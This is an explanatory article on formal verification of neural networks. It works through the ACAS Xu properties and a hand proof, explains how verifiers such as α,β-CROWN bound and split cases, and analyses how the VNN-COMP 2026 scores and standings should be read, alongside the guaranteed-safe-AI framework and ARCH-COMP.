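# Verification competitions and proof metrics as milestones for provable-safety research

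## What a neural-network verifier proves, and how

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a written requirement. A proof covers every input the requirement mentions, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody ran. Computer scientists developed the methods for hardware and conventional software, and since about 2010 a smaller group has adapted them to neural networks. Because an attempted proof either succeeds or fails, researchers can measure progress. They count the properties they have proved, measure how far an input can move before a classifier's answer might change, report the share of a codebase that proofs cover, and rank their tools in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Judging these numbers requires some idea of what a single proof establishes and how a program finds it.

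A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights set in training, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. Much verification work concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves a positive total unchanged (the neuron is "active") and turns a negative one into zero ("inactive"). The rest of a ReLU network is linear, so nearly all the difficulty of verifying it comes from the ReLUs.

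### Specifications and verdicts

A specification, also called a property, is a precise requirement that a system's output meet a given condition for every input in a given set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P a condition on the input and Q a condition on the output. Both conditions are usually linear inequalities, such as "the first input lies between 0 and 1" or "the third output is larger than the second".

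A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or find an input that violates it. Most verifiers search for an input x that satisfies P and violates Q. If the verifier finds one, the specification is falsified and x is the counterexample. If it proves that no such x exists, the specification is verified. The field labels these results with terms from logic, using SAT (satisfiable) for falsified and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) for verified. A verifier may also run out of time or give up, which leaves the property undecided.

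A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if it decides every question given enough time. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. SobolBox, by contrast, samples a network's outputs to search for their extremes and answers UNSAT when the extremes it finds stay within the permitted range. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reproduces the developer's description of those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Such a tool can be good at finding bugs, but its UNSAT answers are well-informed guesses rather than proofs.

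### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes readings about its own aircraft (the ownship) and a nearby one (the intruder) and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its developers had stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics, and explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and five outputs that score the advisories. The system selects the advisory with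 the lowest score.

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations can rule out a bad output between the simulated points. They wrote down ten properties and built a verifier, Reluplex, to check them.

Property 3 covers inputs in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and heading almost exactly opposite to the ownship. The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This means the network must not give the all-clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching fast. At those speeds the two aircraft would cover the gap in under a second, so the property covers only a small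 part of the situations in which an all-clear would be a mistake. It also doesn't establish whether the advisory the network does give would avert the collision.

| Property | Requirement, in plain words | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays at or below 1,500 | 45 | 41 verified, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 verified, 35 falsified |
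| 3 | Intruder close, ahead and approaching: no clear of conflict | 42 | 42 verified |
| 4 | Intruder close, ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: no clear of conflict | 42 | 42 verified |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | verified |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | verified |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
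| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | falsified |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | verified |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | verified |

A person still has to interpret a falsified verdict. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory. An aircraft that is already turning may therefore get an advisory other than clear of conflict even when the intruder is far off. In that case the property was wrong, but the counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

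In VNN-COMP, an "instance" is one network, one specification and one time limit, and a "benchmark" is a set of related instances. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, which test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47.

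Local robustness is another kind of property, and stating it requires no knowledge of aviation. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if changing any or all of x's coordinates by up to δ each never changes the output label. They tested five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At the first point, Reluplex found an input with a different advisory at δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists at δ = 0.025. That proof covers only inputs within 0.025 of that point. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network across all inputs at once, but could prove it only for small networks. For image classifiers, verifiers typically check whether changing every pixel by up to, say, 1/255 of the brightness range could alter the label.

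### What provable-safety research wants from such proofs

Proofs about single networks are one part of a larger programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and it should encode a level of risk that society has chosen. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It covers every future effect that matters to the specification and errs on the side of caution. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can occur, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows.

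The ACAS Xu properties show why the framework includes a world model. All ten relate the network's inputs to its outputs. Proving that aircraft do not collide also requires a description of how they move and respond to advisories. Katz and colleagues say a next step is to combine their method with an existing analysis of the controller's geometry to show that following the advisories avoids collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that without a world model, one can verify only specifications over inputs and outputs.

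A guarantee proved using a world model is subject to the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is about 90 per cent when ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand. To the objection that the world may be too complicated to model, proponents reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

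Dalrymple and colleagues argue for guarantees because testing can miss failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also point to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had better theory. Finally, they argue that a quantitative assessment lets society mandate a level of safety, such as a maximum yearly frequency of accidents of a given size.

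Similar reasoning probably explains why countable results attract funders. According to the acknowledgements in the 2026 competition report, the companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid computing costs, and research support came from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation and an assured-learning programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The acknowledgements don't give the funders' reasons, but a sponsor who cannot follow a proof can still write "solve these 186 instances" into a grant and check at the end whether it happened, which is hard to do with "understand neural networks better".

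### One proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The specification is that y ≤ 2.5 for every such input. A few trials make this plausible, since the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) both give 2 and (0.5, −1) gives 1.5. But the square of possible inputs contains infinitely many points, and a proof must cover all of them.

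The approach that needs the least computation tracks only ranges. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does the difference x₁ − x₂. Each ReLU therefore outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because y reaches 4 only if both neurons output 2 at once. The first does so only when x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₂ = −1. Range arithmetic misses this conflict because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

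Straight lines preserve some of that information. On the range from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line through its two endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Put this in for both neurons:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still 0.5 above the threshold of 2.5. A verifier that stopped here would have to answer "unknown", because the bound exceeds 2.5 but no input has been found for which the network's output does. At (1, 0), the bound is 3 but the network's output is 2, because each line gives 1.5 for a neuron that outputs 1.

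The remaining step is to split the problem into cases, according to the sign of what enters a neuron.

- Suppose x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The first neuron outputs 0, so y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2.
- Suppose x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The first neuron now outputs exactly x₁ + x₂. With the line still standing in for the second neuron, y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can be as large as 3. This side needs another split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂.
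  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, both neurons pass their totals through and y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Every input belongs to at least one of the three final cases, y is at most 2 in each, and the claim is proved.

The work required depended on the threshold as much as on the network. Proving y ≤ 4 would have needed only ranges, and proving y ≤ 3 only the lines. The bound y ≤ 1.9 is false, and the input (1, 0) immediately refutes it.

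### From the toy to a real verifier

Verifiers carry out the same three moves on networks with thousands or millions of weights. The first is interval bound propagation. Given a lower and an upper limit for every value in one layer, the program computes limits for the next. To get an upper limit, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit, then adds up the products and the constant. Applying ReLU to the limits is trivial. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice. The weakness described above compounds with each layer, because every layer discards the relations between neurons and the next starts from ranges that are already too wide.

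*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) describes CROWN, a method based on the second move, replacing each activation function by straight lines. Suppose the total z entering a ReLU neuron lies between l and u. If l is positive or u is negative, the neuron is decided, and the program can treat it exactly. If the range straddles zero, the neuron is undecided. The upper line is then u(z − l)/(u − l), which for the range from −2 to 2 is the (z + 2)/2 of the hand proof. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) notes that any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower line. The program works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by its upper line if increasing the neuron's value raises the output and by its lower line if it reduces the output. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose largest value over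 a box is at a corner given by the signs of the coefficients. Each neuron can have its own lines, and the method also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. For a robustness question, the method gives a certified distance within which no adversarial change exists, though the true distance may be larger.

The choice of lower line affects the bound. If the sign in the toy network changes, so that the output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), an upper bound on the output requires a lower line for the second neuron. A line with slope 0 gives a bound of 2, which is the true maximum, while an equally valid line with slope 1 gives 3. *Fastened CROWN* warns that tighter lines at individual neurons can produce a looser bound at the output, so choosing the tightest line for each neuron separately is not a reliable method. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition,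 adjusts the slopes (the α in its name) by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step numerical optimisation that trains networks.

The third technique is case-splitting, which combines with bounding to form a procedure called branch-and-bound. The program computes a bound and stops if that settles the question. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron, splits the problem into one case where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and repeats the process on each. A case needs no more work once its bound is good enough. Usually a separate search for counterexamples runs first, since a single counterexample disproves the property. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method for including the conditions of each split, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, in the linear bounds.

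A program can also split the inputs rather than the neurons. This proves the toy claim too. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 and recomputing the lines on each of the three strips gives bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, all below 2.5. Splitting the inputs is often efficient for networks with few of them, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT, one of the three verifiers with a perfect result on those networks, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

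But splitting on neurons can prove some true claims that splitting the input box cannot. The stricter claim y ≤ 2 is also true of the toy network, and the same three neuron cases prove it. Splitting the input box never will, because x₁ − x₂ can take either sign in any box around the corner (1, 1), however small, which keeps the bound slightly above 2. Splitting on neurons ends after finitely many steps, with every ReLU fixed as active or inactive. The network is then linear in each remaining case, so an exact method for linear inequalities can settle it. This is why branch-and-bound over ReLU neurons can be complete.

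The 2026 competition results indicate how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a minimal baseline that looks for a counterexample, then applies CROWN and its slope-optimising version, without splitting cases. On the old ACAS Xu benchmark, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Among the tools that also split cases, five proved all 139, CORA proved 137 and Bright proved 133. So bounds alone were enough to prove about 39% of the true properties, and the rest needed splitting.

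Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It builds on simplex, the classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and repeatedly corrects any variable that is out of range or inconsistent with its partner. It splits on a neuron only after five corrections have failed to settle it. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each question. The logic solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, each within about a second, but according to its logs it timed out whenever a question required splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

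### Why the cases multiply

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so n ReLU neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. For a single ACAS Xu network of 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to enumerate. Verification is still possible because most combinations never arise. The bounds decide many neurons outright, and every split narrows the ranges of others. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons decided all the rest.

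The remaining work can still be large. Their 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 splits per network. Proofs also take longer for wider input regions, because a wider region gives every neuron a wider range, and more of the ranges straddle zero. At one of the five points where they tested robustness, proving that no bad input exists took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 for 0.05, 4,344 for 0.075, and 14,560 (about four hours) for 0.1.

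Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether some input within given limits makes a ReLU network's output meet a given condition is NP-complete. This means the problem belongs to NP, the class of problems in which anyone can quickly check a "yes" answer when shown the right evidence. Here the evidence is an input that meets the condition, and checking it takes one run of the network. The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a method that was fast on every network would give fast methods for thousands of problems on which decades of effort have produced none. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

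The proof disguises a known hard problem as a neural network. In that problem, 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and must decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all of them at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which equals 0 when all three parts fail and exactly 1 when at least one holds, however many do. Add up the n clauses and ask whether the output can reach n. It can if and only if the formula has a solution, so a program that could always answer the network question quickly could always solve 3-SAT quickly.

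The trick needs every input to be exactly 0 or 1, but a verifier's inputs range over all numbers between 0 and 1. To force each input x to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues add a small circuit that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and require its value to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work, because x = 0.5 gives 0 and passes. The theorem still holds, because the constraint can be replaced by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0. That expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

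NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verifying a trained network may be much easier. Verifiers can handle even some networks built to be hard. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of 100 instances that encode random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, using circuits modelled on those in the Reluplex proof. Four verifiers each solved all 100 instances.

The theorem shows an asymmetry in the evidence for the two verdicts. A single input is enough to falsify a property, and checking it takes one run of the network, whereas the evidence for a verified property is the whole tree of cases, which has three branches for the toy network and tens of thousands for an ACAS Xu network under property 1.

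## Reading a competition standing

Comparing whole verifiers, rather than single proofs, requires running them on the same problems under the same conditions, and VNN-COMP was set up in 2020 to do this. Dozens of papers on neural-network verification appear each year, many with their own benchmarks. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method to those benchmarks than the methods they compare it with.

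The first edition was a friendly event with no winner. Eight teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could compare the results fairly. In 2021 the organisers introduced common file formats, ran every tool themselves on rented cloud machines and awarded points. If two tools contradicted each other, a majority vote among the tools decided which answer counted as correct. Since 2022 tools have had to produce any counterexample they report. The seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026, with 13 tools from 11 institutions and independent developers.

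### Who sets the questions

Proposers from universities and industry supply the benchmarks, and they don't have to enter a tool. In 2026 they included the aerospace company Collins, which contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components, and a group from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contributed networks that plan the flow of electricity through a grid. According to the organisers' website, VNN-COMP asks each proposer for the networks, the specifications and a way to generate instances from a random seed, which matters because developers may adjust their tools to each benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. A result therefore indicates what a tool can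 do when its own developers have set it up for that kind of problem, and a newcomer who downloads it may get worse results.

The entrants then vote on which benchmarks to score. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and into the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. In 2026 this produced 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances and six extended ones with 245. Developers have a reason to vote for benchmarks that their tools can handle, so the regular track leans toward problems that many current tools already accept. One overview table in the 2026 report labels as extended several benchmarks that are scored as regular in the results. The published totals add up only with all 24 in the regular track.

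Entrants also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular ones, one of them with outside collaborators, and six of the report's nine authors worked on at least one competing tool. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and readers can use the published results to test whether it affected the outcome.

The proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits within a benchmark may add up to at most six hours. A proposer can submit a few instances with long limits or many with short ones. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, totals just under six hours, and safeNLP, which covers small sentence classifiers, has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each, or exactly six hours. The organisers did not apply the cap uniformly, since the report lists two regular benchmarks with budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours.

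Developers can run their tool on one of three machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU), and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU. Ten of the 13 entrants in 2026 chose the newer GPU machine, and the three that ran without a GPU finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. The organisers measure each tool's startup time on tiny networks and adjust the time limits to compensate. These startup times ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. The 2025 rules dropped a bonus for the fastest tools, so speed no longer affects the score as long as the tool answers within the time limit.

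### From answers to points

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and scale the result so that the best tool gets 100:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) ÷ (the best tool's points).

A tool whose points are negative gets 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so the maximum in the 2026 regular track was 2,400.

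The CIFAR100 benchmark asks 200 robustness questions about two image classifiers. α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and found 33 counterexamples, which makes 160 answers and 1,600 points. No tool earned more, so 1,600 points became a score of 100. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, proved 104 properties and found 33 counterexamples, which earned 1,370 points and a score of 85.6 (1,370 as a percentage of 1,600). A tool can score 100 without solving every instance. α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 undecided, and on another benchmark it scored 100 with 38 answers out of 60.

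On safeNLP, NeuralSAT settled 963 of the 1,080 instances, or 89.2 per cent, which earned 9,630 points. The organisers also penalised 86 of its answers, deducting 12,900 points. Its total was −3,270 and its score was 0. SuperSimple, the minimal baseline that never splits cases, settled only 823 instances but made no errors, and scored 76.2.

The 150-point penalty is meant to discourage guessing. Suppose a tool cannot finish a proof but estimates that the property is true with probability p. Answering "verified" gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 15/16, or about 94 per cent. The deterrent is weaker in practice, because a false "verified" is penalized only if some entrant finds a counterexample.

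Since every benchmark has the same weight, one answer counts for much more on a small benchmark than on a large one. The table shows how much a single answer changes a tool's final score, assuming the best tool's points stay the same.

| Benchmark | Instances the best tool solved | Gain from one more correct answer | Loss from one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 12 | 8.3 | the whole score |
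| VGGNet16 (a large image classifier) | 18 | 5.6 | 83.3 |
| Traffic signs | 36 | 2.8 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR100 | 160 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

One more answer on cersyve is therefore worth as much as 90 more on safeNLP. A single error can also wipe out a verifier's score on a small benchmark. The verifier nnenum, from Stony Brook University, solved three instances of cersyve and got one wrong, and scored 0.

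### The 2026 standings

Ladner and colleagues publish the final scores of the regular track along with several counts that do not affect the ranking. "Penalised" covers wrong answers and reported counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

| Place | Tool | Score | Verified | Falsified | Total solved | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
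| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
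| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The same two tools led the extended track, where α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600, Vibecheck 574 and PyRAT 478.

α,β-CROWN scored 100 on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Its largest loss, 38.5 points, came on ViT, a set of questions about small transformer networks for images, where ACT reported all 200 properties as verified and no other tool produced a counterexample to any of them. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, finished 65.4 points behind. The traffic-signs benchmark accounts for 38.9 of those points: α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22. So more than half of the gap between first and second place comes from 14 counterexamples on a benchmark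 with 45 questions. The two tools are much closer to each other than to the rest of the field, and their order depends on the choice of benchmarks more than the table suggests.

The order of third and fourth place is even more delicate. If NeuralSAT had left its 86 penalised safeNLP instances unanswered, it would have scored 89.2 on that benchmark and finished with about 1,814.7, one point ahead of PyRAT. This doesn't make the ranking unfair, since users need a verifier to be right and 86 bad answers are a good reason to prefer PyRAT. But the two differ mostly in their reliability on one benchmark, and NeuralSAT proved more properties overall.

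The α,β-CROWN team wrote seven of the benchmarks, but leaving those out would not change the first four places. On the other 17, α,β-CROWN scored 100 every time, for a total of 1,700, against about 1,633 for Vibecheck, 1,433 for PyRAT and 1,373 for NeuralSAT. On the team's own seven, α,β-CROWN scored 644.0 and Vibecheck 646.1. α,β-CROWN's only penalised answer came on one of those seven, SoundnessBench, which the team had built to catch verifiers' mistakes. The team could still have a subtler advantage, because its benchmarks reflect its view of which problems matter, and other groups have tuned their tools to them as well.

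A low total can reflect narrow coverage instead of weak performance. Bright, from the University of Kent, supports only ordinary fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. It entered 11 benchmarks and averaged 91 on them. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, averaged only about 60 but entered 19 benchmarks and finished two places higher. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours tools that support every benchmark. They think this usefully encourages teams to build tools that are easy to apply to new problems, but worry that it may deter new teams. Results on similar benchmarks are more useful than overall place for somebody choosing a verifier for a particular small ReLU network. A score of zero can also be misleading. Agate, a one-person project, did poorly largely because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

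Scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so they also depend on which other tools enter. Without ACT's 200 verdicts on ViT, α,β-CROWN's 123 would have been the best result there, and its total would have been about 2,382 points instead of 2,344 with the same answers. The total therefore doesn't measure progress and can't be meaningfully compared with a total from another year.

### Counting verified properties

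The report also has a table of "instances verified", with α,β-CROWN first at 3,164 out of 3,373. That total combines 1,982 properties that the tool proved and 1,182 that it refuted, so in more than a third of the "verified" instances the network violates the requirement. Only the 1,982 should be counted as proofs, though a press release or grant report could easily present the whole total that way.

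A second problem with the raw total is that one benchmark, safeNLP, makes up 34 per cent of it. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, including all 1,080 in safeNLP, 418 by proof and 662 by counterexample. In the official score, safeNLP is one benchmark of 24. Its networks are also among the smallest in the competition, with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters but contributes only 18 instances, whose specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The raw total counts a proof about either network equally. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's total falls to 2,084, with 1,564 proofs and 520 counterexamples.

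The weighting also affects the order of the tools. Bright solved more instances than NNV, and ACT solved more than SuperSimple, yet Bright and ACT finished behind those tools in the official standings. Of SuperSimple's 1,551 solved instances, 823 came from safeNLP.

SuperSimple's results across the regular track, like those on ACAS Xu, indicate how many instances require advanced techniques. The tool found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. On safeNLP it found all 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but fewer than half of the proofs. Most violations in these benchmarks are easy to find, and the leading tools stand out mainly for what they can prove. Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. One candidate is MalBeWare, a benchmark of malware classifiers, on which SuperSimple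 solved 149 of 150 instances.

A tool can score 100 on a benchmark without proving any property. The traffic-signs benchmark asks whether small changes to a photograph of a road sign can change the answer of networks whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on it by finding 36 counterexamples, with 9 instances left undecided and no proofs. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both scored 100 on smart-turn with 50 counterexamples and no proofs, and four tools did the same on a variant of ACAS Xu that tests monotonicity. These results are useful, since developers often need to know that a network breaks a requirement. But a sponsor looking for evidence that such networks are safe would find evidence that they are not. It is also hard to tell what the smart-turn networks got wrong, because the organisers had not yet obtained a description of the benchmark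 when they wrote the report.

The percentage of instances solved also depends on how the proposer selected them. For CIFAR100, the α,β-CROWN team first removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, because those instances would no longer distinguish the tools. As expected, SuperSimple proved none of the remaining properties. α,β-CROWN solved 80 per cent of the instances left after this filtering, which doesn't mean that 80 per cent of CIFAR100 images have a robustness property that can be proved or refuted.

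The "challenging certified training" benchmark can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, trained six image classifiers with methods that make them easier to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool timed out on 2,994 of these 60,000 questions, so it settled about 95 per cent. He then sorted the questions by how long they had taken and chose 60, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, or 63 per cent. The networks and the tool's basic method were the same. The contest's shorter time limit (six minutes on average) probably played some part, but most of the drop presumably comes from the choice of questions.

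### What the competition does well

These cautions mostly apply to summaries of the results. The results themselves are unusually easy to inspect, because the organisers publish the benchmarks, each tool's answers and the scoring scripts. All the recomputed figures above come from the published tables. Readers can also apply a different weighting, or look only at the benchmarks they care about, such as aircraft controllers.

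Since 2021, the competition's networks have come in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and its specifications in VNN-LIB, a small language for stating conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. A company can put its own network and requirement in these formats and try several verifiers on them without learning each tool's conventions.

The format also limits which properties a benchmark can test. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express a property that compares two networks, or two runs of the same network. It also had no trigonometric functions, so the power-grid group built the equations for checking a plan into the network itself. Another benchmark, about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, needed an output condition that depends on the input, so its network has an added connection that copies the input to the output. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, allows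 several networks and nonlinear conditions. Every regular benchmark now has a version in the new format, and four of the six extended ones exist only in that format.

Counterexamples are the most trustworthy part of the results, since one run of the network is enough to check them. The organisers run the network on the input a tool submits, using the standard program ONNX Runtime, and test whether the output violates the specification. They ignore the output the tool reports. Anyone with the files can repeat this, and in 2026 the organisers fixed the software versions so that others can also reproduce borderline cases. There is no equivalent check for "verified" answers yet. Ladner and colleagues list requiring solvers to supply a proof with each one as a longer-term goal.

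In 2026 the organisers also released the evaluation platform as open-source software. A research group can run it on its own server to test a tool under the competition's procedure before submitting it. This cuts the organisers' cloud bill and lets other people check claims such as "our new method would have come third".

### A friendly competition for networks in control loops

Nearly all VNN-COMP questions, like the ten ACAS Xu properties, leave out what happens when a network's decisions change its own situation. Another yearly event, ARCH-COMP, has a category for this problem, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* as complementary to VNN-COMP. In the category's eighth edition, in 2026, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, including a car keeping its distance, a quadrotor, a spacecraft approaching another to dock, and an inverted pendulum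 on a cart.

Each benchmark consists of a network, a set of starting states, a requirement and equations for how the physical system moves. A typical tool bounds the commands the network could give from any starting state, then uses the equations to bound where the system could be by the next command. It repeats this until the end of the benchmark's time period. If the resulting regions never touch a forbidden area, the requirement holds for every starting state. Excess width in the bounds compounds from round to round, much as it does from layer to layer in interval bound propagation. In the spacecraft benchmark, which covers 40 seconds with a new command every second, simulated runs looked stable, but the bounds computed by CORA grew so much that the result was "unknown".

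One of the benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is closely related to ACAS Xu and illustrates the difference between the two events. Nine small networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or hold back, issuing a new advisory every second. The requirement applies to positions rather than single advisories. Another aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically during the first ten seconds. That aircraft starts about 130 feet below the pilot's own, which is descending at one of four speeds from 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second. The pilot has some freedom in following an advisory, so the tools can assume either a middling response or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. With the middling response, CORA proved the requirement for the two slower descents and refuted it for the two faster ones. With the worst response, it proved the requirement only for the slowest.

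A proof of this kind depends on the equations of motion, which serve as the world model in the guaranteed-safe-AI framework. In these benchmarks the equations are short and everyone agrees to accept them, so the competition tests reasoning about a model but not how well the model matches a real aircraft or spacecraft.

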